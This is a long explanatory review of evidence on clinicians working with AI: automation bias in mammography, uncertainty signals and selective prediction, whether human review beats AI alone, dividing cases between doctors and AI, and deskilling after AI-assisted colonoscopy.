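Among scans the software had tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 scans (1.3 per 10,000) when at least one of them used the software, and 25 in 107,164 (2.3 per 10,000) when neither did. At the higher rate, they would have found about 36 cancers in the first group. Complacency could explain this gap, but the numbers are small and radiologists chose which scans to read with the software, so the groups may not be comparable. Radiologists sent about 5% of the tagged scans in each group to a consensus conference, which suggests that those using the software were still willing to question a normal tag.

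Even if the faster reading caused radiologists to miss some cancers, it may have been a sensible use of time. At 2.3 cancers per 10,000 scans, spending an extra 14 seconds on every tagged scan would take almost 17 hours for each cancer in the group. Radiologists could spend those hours on scans more likely to show cancer.

Cancers that radiologists missed would appear only later, as interval cancers, and Eisemann and colleagues planned to look for these after two to three years. The Swedish MASAI trial could give a more reliable answer because it assigned women to the two groups at random. Its researchers are running the AI on the control group's scans to compare how radiologists perform on low-risk scans with and without AI help, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

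Outside screening, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that looked for signs of doctors copying a chatbot. A classifier could not reliably tell whether a note came from a doctor who had the chatbot's help. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test would probably miss a doctor who occasionally accepted a wrong suggestion.

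### Judging before seeing the advice

Clinicians often do better by deferring to an AI that is more accurate than they are, so a remedy for automation bias should not simply teach them to distrust AI. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, a simulation study, found that automation bias worsened results when several people read each scan but improved them when only one person did.

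The German software showed its warnings only after the radiologist had made a decision. If she judged a scan unsuspicious and the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted her to reconsider. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, so they were not simply obeying the software. Cancer was confirmed in 204 of the women whose alerts they accepted. Eisemann and colleagues say the programme would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other radiologist reading the scan might have caught some.

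But the same software showed its normal tags before radiologists had judged the scans. It protected them from its false alarms but not from its misses, which were the errors that hurt readers most in the English eye-tracking study. Hiding the normal tag until the radiologist had judged the scan would fix this, but she would then have to read every scan with full attention and would lose much of the time the software saves.

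When a physician makes a diagnosis before consulting a language model, the model can echo it, as happened in Everett and colleagues' trial, *Tool to teammate*. The order made no clear difference to physicians' accuracy, but the researchers planted no errors, so the trial gives little evidence of how well judging first protects physicians when the model is wrong. The team that ran the 2025 eye-tracking study is now testing whether to show AI marks immediately or only on request, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

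### Showing or withholding uncertain advice

A tool can also indicate how far to trust each answer. At the Radiological Society of North America's conference in December 2026, researchers presented software that sorts mammograms into reliably positive, reliably negative and uncertain zones. In the uncertain zone, radiologists should rely on their own judgment. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a mean sensitivity of 95% with this guidance, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI.

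Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly. Only 66.4% of the scans that radiologists cleared without AI were healthy. In ordinary screening almost all cleared scans are healthy, so the test must have included a very high share of cancers. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says larger reader studies are needed.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who also ran the Pakistani trial, tested a similar signal for language models. They gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the advice for three. They told half of the physicians how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmarks and showed them a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each case. These physicians' reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than those of physicians offered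 only the advice, with an uncertainty range from 1.4 to 13.9.

The rating was the average judgment of three language models from different families. This can work well for planted errors, which other models are likely to spot. It would work less well for a model's natural mistakes, because Kim and colleagues found that different language models often choose the same wrong answer. A physician could see a green light beside a diagnosis that all of the models had got wrong.

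Selective prediction goes further and withholds answers that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested it with 259 US clinicians, using written cases of patients with breathing failure. Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction. For the other, the researchers hid all the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the predictions that the researchers hid from the second group.

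| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without having the condition | Had the condition but went untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong predictions hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment but did not reduce the missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the AI showed no prediction, clinicians may have assumed that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Missing a needed treatment may be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed treatment only 2 percentage points more often than without AI, compared with 13 points for the rest, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

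This was a favourable test of selective prediction, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and it would still show clinicians some wrong ones.

The mammography software also leaves uncertain scans to radiologists' judgment, yet its users missed fewer cancers. Having only one question to answer for each scan may have helped them. The hospital clinicians were weighing three conditions at once, and the predictions they could still see may have drawn their attention away from the condition whose prediction was hidden.

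### More prompts and inserted test cases

Taib and colleagues recommend setting the AI's threshold to miss as few cancers as possible, since readers can dismiss false alarms. This would put more marks on each scan, which could slow readers down. Median reading time was already 34 seconds with four or more marks, compared with 25 with none, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The recommendation also comes from a study of experienced readers, but inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study often believed false alarms, so a hospital with many trainees might get more unnecessary tests.

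Hospitals could also test radiologists by adding old scans with known answers to their daily lists, including some that the AI got wrong. None of the experiments above evaluated this. The closest proposal comes from Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, who recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local scans. She warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system may not notice when a software update makes it worse, according to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. Her tests would detect a decline in the AI, but not in the radiologists' vigilance.

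Inserted cases would measure vigilance directly, and clinicians would see AI errors more often. The radiologist in the earlier example sees three of the software's misses a year. Inserting one a week would add about 50 and take her less than half an hour of extra reading a year, at 30 seconds a scan. She might also start to reject correct advice, so a trial would need to count the cancers she dismissed against the AI's advice as well as the misses she caught.

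## Whether a human reviewer improves on the AI alone

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue in their August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors and AI together. They expect that a doctor who checks the AI's work will then usually add more errors than she removes, for example by dismissing a cancer that the software correctly marked.

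According to Medical Economics, the essay gives two reasons to expect doctors to be poor reviewers. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override advice from software even after hearing that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is that doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it. The precedent is chess, where a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer alone for years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. By 2017, computers alone had overtaken even the best such teams.

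The two Khoslas have a financial stake in the essay's conclusion, and Neal Khosla has written that his company, Curai, set out to prove that AI could outperform humans at medicine's cognitive work (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). That is a good reason to check the evidence, although the essay's main argument is arithmetical.

### When overruling the AI helps

Suppose an AI gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also spoils a share *w* of the AI's right answers by overruling them. Review reduces the number of errors only if

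*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

The left side is the errors the reviewer removes, and the right side is the errors the reviewer adds. The table applies this to 10,000 cases and a reviewer who corrects 40% of the AI's errors.

| AI's error rate | AI's errors | Errors corrected | AI's right answers | Share of right answers the reviewer can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 9,500 | 2.1% |
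| 1% | 100 | 40 | 9,900 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 9,990 | 0.04% |

The last row uses an example from Emanuel, who told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to be making a mistake than catching one. At that accuracy, the reviewer in the table would do worse than the AI alone if they wrongly overruled more than one right answer in 2,500.

A correction rate of 40% may be too high. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, physicians who had not seen a language model's answers listed the right diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases the model missed. Seeing the answers may lower the rate. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on non-medical tasks. People with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

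But *w* can also fall, because a doctor who has learned that the AI is nearly always right will overrule it less. In the extreme case she accepts every output, and the hospital pays for her time without any change in accuracy. Better AI therefore makes review harmful only if doctors keep overruling it more often than its record justifies.

The condition also counts every mistake equally, as average error does. Weighting mistakes by severity can reverse the result, as it could for DERM, the skin cancer program used in England. On the estimates that NICE used, a professional's review would find about 18 more cancers per 10,000 referrals. But reviewers at two hospital trusts overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's decisions to discharge, nearly all of them for harmless lesions. Given the share of harmless lesions that DERM cleared in its two comparative studies, that would mean very roughly 1,700 to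 3,400 unneeded appointments, or 100 to 200 for each extra cancer found. Review would therefore make average error much worse, but it would still be worthwhile if a missed skin cancer is more than 100 to 200 times as bad as an unneeded appointment.

### Comparisons with the AI alone

To test the essay's claim, a study has to measure people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

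| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The last row is the essay's main evidence. One experiment in the collection shows the pattern well because it used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. To reach 90%, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

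At least 20 of the 106 experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics. Many of the others tested students or paid online workers, and some involved subjects unrelated to medicine, such as hotel reviews and birds. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, though, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which resembles the arrangement that doctors defend.

The pattern has held since the arrival of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and pool 420 newer papers. Human-AI teams again beat people alone (+0.53) but did worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone (−0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

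Reviews confined to medicine support a weaker claim. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of clinicians and medical AI did not outperform the AI alone, but it did not find that doctors made the AI worse. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. In two of these studies combined, clinicians working with a model scored 4.9 percentage points higher on diagnosis and treatment planning than clinicians alone, but a similar study could plausibly find anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the model alone, the team did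 not always beat it.

Many studies that seem to favour human-AI teams don't compare them with the AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 healthcare studies, of which 121 reported benefits. Most of those benefits were improvements over clinicians working without AI, and they included speed and user acceptance as well as accuracy. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone.

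Among clinical results, the essay's supporters most often quote a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports median scores of 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This is weak evidence about review, because the physicians had to decide what to ask the chatbot and were not given its answer to check. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* points out that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced chatbot before.

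The lung pathology trial by Guo and colleagues more closely resembles human review of an AI's answers. Seeing the model's output made the pathologists more accurate, but they were still wrong in 8.3% of readings, while the model was wrong in only 2.3%. If they had always accepted its answer, they would have made 120 errors instead of about 440. In at least 6% of readings, they must have given a wrong answer when the model was right. Even a reviewer who corrected all of the model's errors would do worse than the model alone if they introduced new errors in more than 2.3% of readings.

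But the same model often wrongly predicted that cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, so a reviewer has far more to correct on that task. Whether review helps has to be determined for each task, even when the software is the same.

### How radiologists combine their evidence with the AI's

epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where they think doctors and AI still work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. The most detailed experiment on the subject gives little support to that exception.

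Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. Against a reference standard set by five experienced chest radiologists, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists in the study. Optimally combining the AI's estimate with a radiologist's would have raised the AUC to 0.88.

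The radiologists did not get that gain. Seeing the AI's estimates moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average did not make them more accurate. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that a patient did not have the disease, and less accurate when it was unsure. Clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates about 4% closer to the reference standard.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, about 0.26 compared with 0.88 for their own. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same image.

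An invented example shows how the second mistake does harm. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a faint shadow on an X-ray leads a radiologist to put this patient's chance at 40%. The AI also gives 40%, based on the same shadow. This adds no new information, so she should stay at 40%. If she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she will multiply the odds a second time and arrive at 80%. Even if she gives it only about a quarter of that weight, she will arrive at 51%, which could be enough to order a test. A theoretical paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), finds that this double counting can make it best to withhold a weak AI from people until it improves.

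Averages also hide differences between radiologists. Yu and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 140 radiologists from the same experiment found that AI improved the performance of some and worsened that of others. In the 2026 version, 48% of radiologists improved with AI. In the 2024 analysis, specialty, years of practice and previous use of AI did not reliably predict who would benefit, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Artificial intelligence unpredictably impacts radiologist performance*. Nor did the weaker radiologists reliably gain more. A hospital therefore can't pick its reviewers by seniority. How accurately a radiologist judges her own accuracy is a more promising predictor, according to a 2026 study by Daniel Martin that Agarwal and colleagues cite.

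The software in this experiment dates from 2019 and was given only the X-ray. The radiologists had studied fifty examples of its output but were otherwise new to it, so practice might help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 of 74 told participants whether their answers were right. In studies that gave this feedback, human–AI teams tended to do better than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, and in studies that did not, they tended to do worse (+0.12 against −0.17). However, the difference is uncertain, and no study had varied feedback deliberately. Feedback would be hard to provide in screening, where a missed cancer may take years to appear.

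### Rare failures and missing facts

The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients. Southwick reports the cardiologist Eric Topol's verdict that AI's superiority "remains unproven" in real-world medicine. Some trials have tested AI with real patients. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But that trial compared AI with ordinary care, so it can't show whether having a doctor check the AI's doses would have made them better or worse.

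A larger gap in the argument is that *e* is an average, and a reviewer may matter most when the AI is far from its average. The model in the earlier example normally misjudges 4% of patients but has a one-in-100 chance each year of a flaw that raises this to 24%. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors and spoils 2% of its right answers. For every 10,000 patients, she adds a net 32 errors in a normal year but removes a net 808 in a year with the flaw.

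If the model is flawed in one year out of 100, review is still not worthwhile on average, because the flaw would have to occur about once every 26 years to justify it. Reviewers may also do worse than 40% on a systematic error. The doctors who missed certain cases of sepsis would not have corrected a model trained on their records. The random checks described earlier would reveal a flaw this large with far less work than reviewing every patient. But they would not protect a single patient with a new disease, or a small group that nobody had thought to test. Those patients' only protection may be a doctor who looks at every case, if she is still looking carefully.

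Reviewers may also have information the AI lacks. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a patch on a chest X-ray that could be fluid, pus or blood. It is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without one. The AI in their experiment was not given the patient's history, partly because privacy law makes such records slow to prepare for training. Newer models can read a patient's notes, so this advantage will shrink for recorded information but last longer for what a doctor notices in the room and does not record.

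### What the medical associations defend

The AMA calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it assists doctors. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, holds that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". Under a framework the AMA published with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026, physicians are responsible for balancing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's preferences and goals.

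Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, defend a version of this position without relying on doctors being more accurate. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that somebody must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the outcome, and that AI cannot do this however accurate it becomes. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Robert Wachter also agrees that AI will learn to make sense of messy real cases, but he objects that the essay he is responding to neglects what physicians bring to patients beyond diagnosis and choice of treatment.

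Keeping a doctor involved can be justified even if the AI alone makes fewer errors. The choice between surgery and watchful waiting, for example, depends on what the patient wants, which accuracy scores don't measure. A doctor could accept the AI's diagnosis and still make this choice with the patient. But a doctor who is accountable for a diagnosis will want the power to change it, and every change risks replacing a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. Current law and payment rules assume doctors have that power. epocrates notes that US reimbursement has no category for care without a clinician, which also makes it hard to test AI alone on real patients.

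### Dividing the cases

A hospital can have a reviewer check only some of the AI's cases. Suppose the AI errs in 5% of 10,000 cases and is confident about 8,000 of them but unsure about the other 2,000. Suppose also that a reviewer corrects 40% of the AI's errors and changes 2.1% of its right answers to wrong ones.

| | AI's errors | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
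| 8,000 confident cases | 80 | 32 | 166 | 214 |
| 2,000 uncertain cases | 420 | 168 | 33 | 285 |
| All cases | 500 | 200 | 199 | 499 |

Having the reviewer check every case barely reduces errors. If the reviewer sees only the uncertain cases, the total falls to 365 errors (80 + 285), with a fifth of the work.

Agarwal and colleagues used their radiologists' results to calculate the best way to divide cases between them and the AI. The AI would decide alone when it is confident, and most of the other cases would go to a radiologist who does not see its estimate. If missing a disease is very harmful, radiologists would be involved in about half of the cases. Compared with radiologists reading everything, the most accurate division would also have saved $4.90 of the roughly $10 that each reading cost. The calculations used past cases and considered one finding at a time, and nobody in the experiment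 worked under such a system.

Few studies have directly tested dividing a task between a person and an AI. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments fixed in advance which parts each would do. Their teams did slightly better than the person or the AI alone, but the difference could be due to chance. The 2026 update also links dividing the work to better results, though the studies that did this may have differed in other ways. The possible gain depends on how often people are right where the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that this happened on only 8.9% of items across a range of general tasks, and that combining the two sets of answers added 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy.

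Division also depends on the AI having low confidence in the cases it is likely to get wrong. In the table, 80 errors are among the confident cases, which no doctor would see. If the model were confidently wrong about a disease missing from its training data, those errors would add to the 80. The hospital could send radiologists a random sample of confident cases without saying which they were. This would help reveal such a failure and address a problem that Agarwal and colleagues left for later work. Radiologists who know that the AI was unsure about every scan on their list may expect disease more often and start to find it in healthy patients.

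## Loss of clinical skill after AI is introduced

Sending an AI's uncertain scans to radiologists works only if they can still read those scans well alone. Relying on the tool could cause deskilling, the loss of that unaided ability. Doctors also have to work without the tool when it fails or doesn't cover the patient's condition. For example, DERM doesn't cover moles on the palms and soles. A doctor who checks an AI's answer also needs enough skill to notice a mistake.

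Deskilling can also make an AI look better than it is. Suppose doctors find a disease in 28% of patients before their hospital buys an AI. A few months later, they find it in 25% with the AI on and 22% with it off. A trial that begins then would show that the AI adds three percentage points, although the doctors found the disease more often before the hospital bought it.

Some skills are not worth keeping. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, surgeons learned to handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. Spotting disease on a scan may also stop being worth keeping as a skill, but only once software does it reliably for every patient.

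*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. These fears are not evidence that clinicians have lost skills.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

An experienced doctor can lose a skill, while a trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire it. An October 2026 article in *JAMA* calls the trainee's problem "never-skilling", according to Skai.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). *AI as Teammate* (2026) argues that losing a skill is easier to notice than never-skilling because the doctor's earlier results show what she could do, and that it is in principle easier to reverse because the hospital can restore the practice. A trainee has no earlier results, so a hospital would have to compare her with trainees who learned without AI.

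A doctor who does worse when an AI tool is switched off has not necessarily lost skill, because the tool may have been catching things she has always missed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) therefore proposes two measurements for tools that help people check facts, and they suit medicine equally well. The first compares people's results with and without the tool on the same day. The second tests people later, on new cases and without the tool, and compares them with people who spent the same period practising unaided. Showing that anyone has got worse also requires a test from before the tool was introduced.

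### Four Polish colonoscopy centres

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel, often to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Nobody knows how many adenomas an endoscopist overlooks, so hospitals track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. Removing adenomas prevents some cancers, and a high rate is probably also a sign of careful inspection. Guidelines set a minimum of 25%.

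AI for colonoscopy draws a box around suspected growths on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who had used the AI performed when it was off.

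Four Polish centres installed the software in late 2021 as part of a trial. It was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared roughly three months before installation with three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the software in place. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

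| | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Across the 1,443 procedures done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell by 6.0 percentage points after AI was introduced (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell in all four centres. When doctors used the AI, they still found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before its introduction, although that difference could be due to chance.

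In a trial run in the later period, the AI would have appeared to add 2.9 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier randomised trials may have arisen in this way, because doctors treating the comparison group may also have been using AI on other patients.

### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no group of doctors who went without AI during the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the extra work may have tired or hurried the doctors. But these counts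 leave out the screening procedures the doctors were no longer doing, so their total workload may have grown much less.

The change in patients is a more serious problem. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result, but the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. If patients from the waiting lists had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without the AI. The table shows this pattern, but deskilling combined with a weak AI could also explain it.

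The researchers also had no record of withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, so they could not use it to check whether the doctors were rushing. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if their high starting rates were partly luck.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall, but this is weak evidence against a loss of skill. Doctors found only about 50 advanced adenomas before the AI was introduced and 40 afterwards, and the uncertainty range includes a fall of almost half. The total number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, though chance could explain that.

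Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over 27 years. Osmani suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less focused and motivated without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI to detect polyps. A doctor who keeps that habit when working without AI will miss more polyps, but she may recover quickly once she notices.

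Aviation gives some reason to expect this pattern. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their awareness of the situation and their ability to diagnose faults. Similarly, the Polish endoscopists still steered the camera to the far end of the bowel in about 99% of procedures, but they found abnormalities less often.

Budzyń and colleagues tested only one AI system, but they argue that people tend to over-rely on any such tool and that this one performs much like its competitors.

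van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the study's title, offer a less worrying interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The study did not measure those other parts of the task, so it can't show whether the doctors got better at them.

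In the same correspondence, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried more about trainees and about sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that the study left out of its detection rate. The Polish researchers agreed in their reply that the loss might be greater for those growths, which take more effort to see. They described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

### Two studies that found no loss

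Yuichi Mori, a researcher on the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian trial with a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that needs no laboratory test.

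| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. But the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one, because the uncertainty range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI also did not help these doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it.

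Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, deskilling might fade once doctors work unaided again.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) put AI in half of one centre's endoscopy rooms for three years, so doctors used it for some patients and not others, as in Poland. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Unaided detection improved among doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced, and stayed about the same among the rest.

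*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls this reassuring but points out that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI on its team. The study also had no comparison group of doctors working without AI, who might have improved even more over the three years.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter, offers a different interpretation of the Japanese data. Doctors found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm and above without AI than with it, and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, the detection rate could rise without any cancers being prevented, and would no longer be a good measure of skill. However, the researchers matched patients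 statistically rather than assigning them at random. Because cancers are usually easier to see than small adenomas, such a large difference may mean that the patients examined without AI were sicker to begin with.

### Trainees

A tool that points out polyps could teach a trainee what to look for. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) compared three endoscopists in Kraków who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 independent colonoscopies, all done without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile lesions (12.5% compared with 7.1%) and seem to have spent about a minute longer on inspection.

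This result is the opposite of never-skilling, but it comes from six doctors who were not randomly assigned. Orzeszko and colleagues cite detection rates of 14% to 36% among trainees, so even with 6,000 patients, a five-point gap could easily come from which three doctors were in each group.

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did better while the AI was on but were not significantly better afterwards than before. On average, 17 months passed between their first and last phases. They might have improved over that time without AI, in which case an unchanged result would mean they had learned less than they otherwise would have. The trial had no comparison group of trainees working without AI.

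### Radiology

Direct evidence on deskilling in radiology is very limited. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched across medicine and found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. No published study appears to have tested radiologists' unaided reading before they began using AI and again after months of use.

In the closest study, *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight residents (doctors in specialist training) in Brescia scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays. When AI help was optional, they asked for it in 70% of cases. The help reduced their errors, and they resisted the AI's larger mistakes. The experiment did not test how well they would read X-rays alone after a year with the software.

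Some small studies have found that training with AI can improve trainees' skill at reading medical images. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised study of 12 residents learning to classify breast ultrasound images. Afterwards, those who had studied alone scored 38 on average, those who had learned with computer assistance scored 52, and those taught by an expert scored 54. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* reports that medical students who practised on 100 cases with AI became better at finding hip fractures, while students in another study, who practised on only 15 cases, did not improve significantly at reading chest X-rays.

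These were short courses meant to teach. A resident who uses AI to get through the day's scans may learn much less from it. In Singapore, senior residents found 64.1% of breast cancers with AI and 55.4% without it, according to *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*. Consultants gained only two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Residents therefore have more reason than consultants to keep using the AI, even though they have more left to learn.

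### How often the tool must be on

If AI improves detection when it is on and weakens doctors when it is off, its overall effect depends on how often they use it. Suppose the detection rate is 28% before the AI arrives. Afterwards it is 34% with the AI on and 22% with it off. If doctors use the AI in a share *p* of procedures, the average is

34*p* + 22(1 − *p*)

This equals 28 when *p* is one half, so the hospital finds adenomas in more patients than before only if it uses the AI in more than half of procedures. In general, the break-even share is the drop in the detection rate without the AI divided by the difference between the rates with the AI on and off. Here that is 6 ÷ 12.

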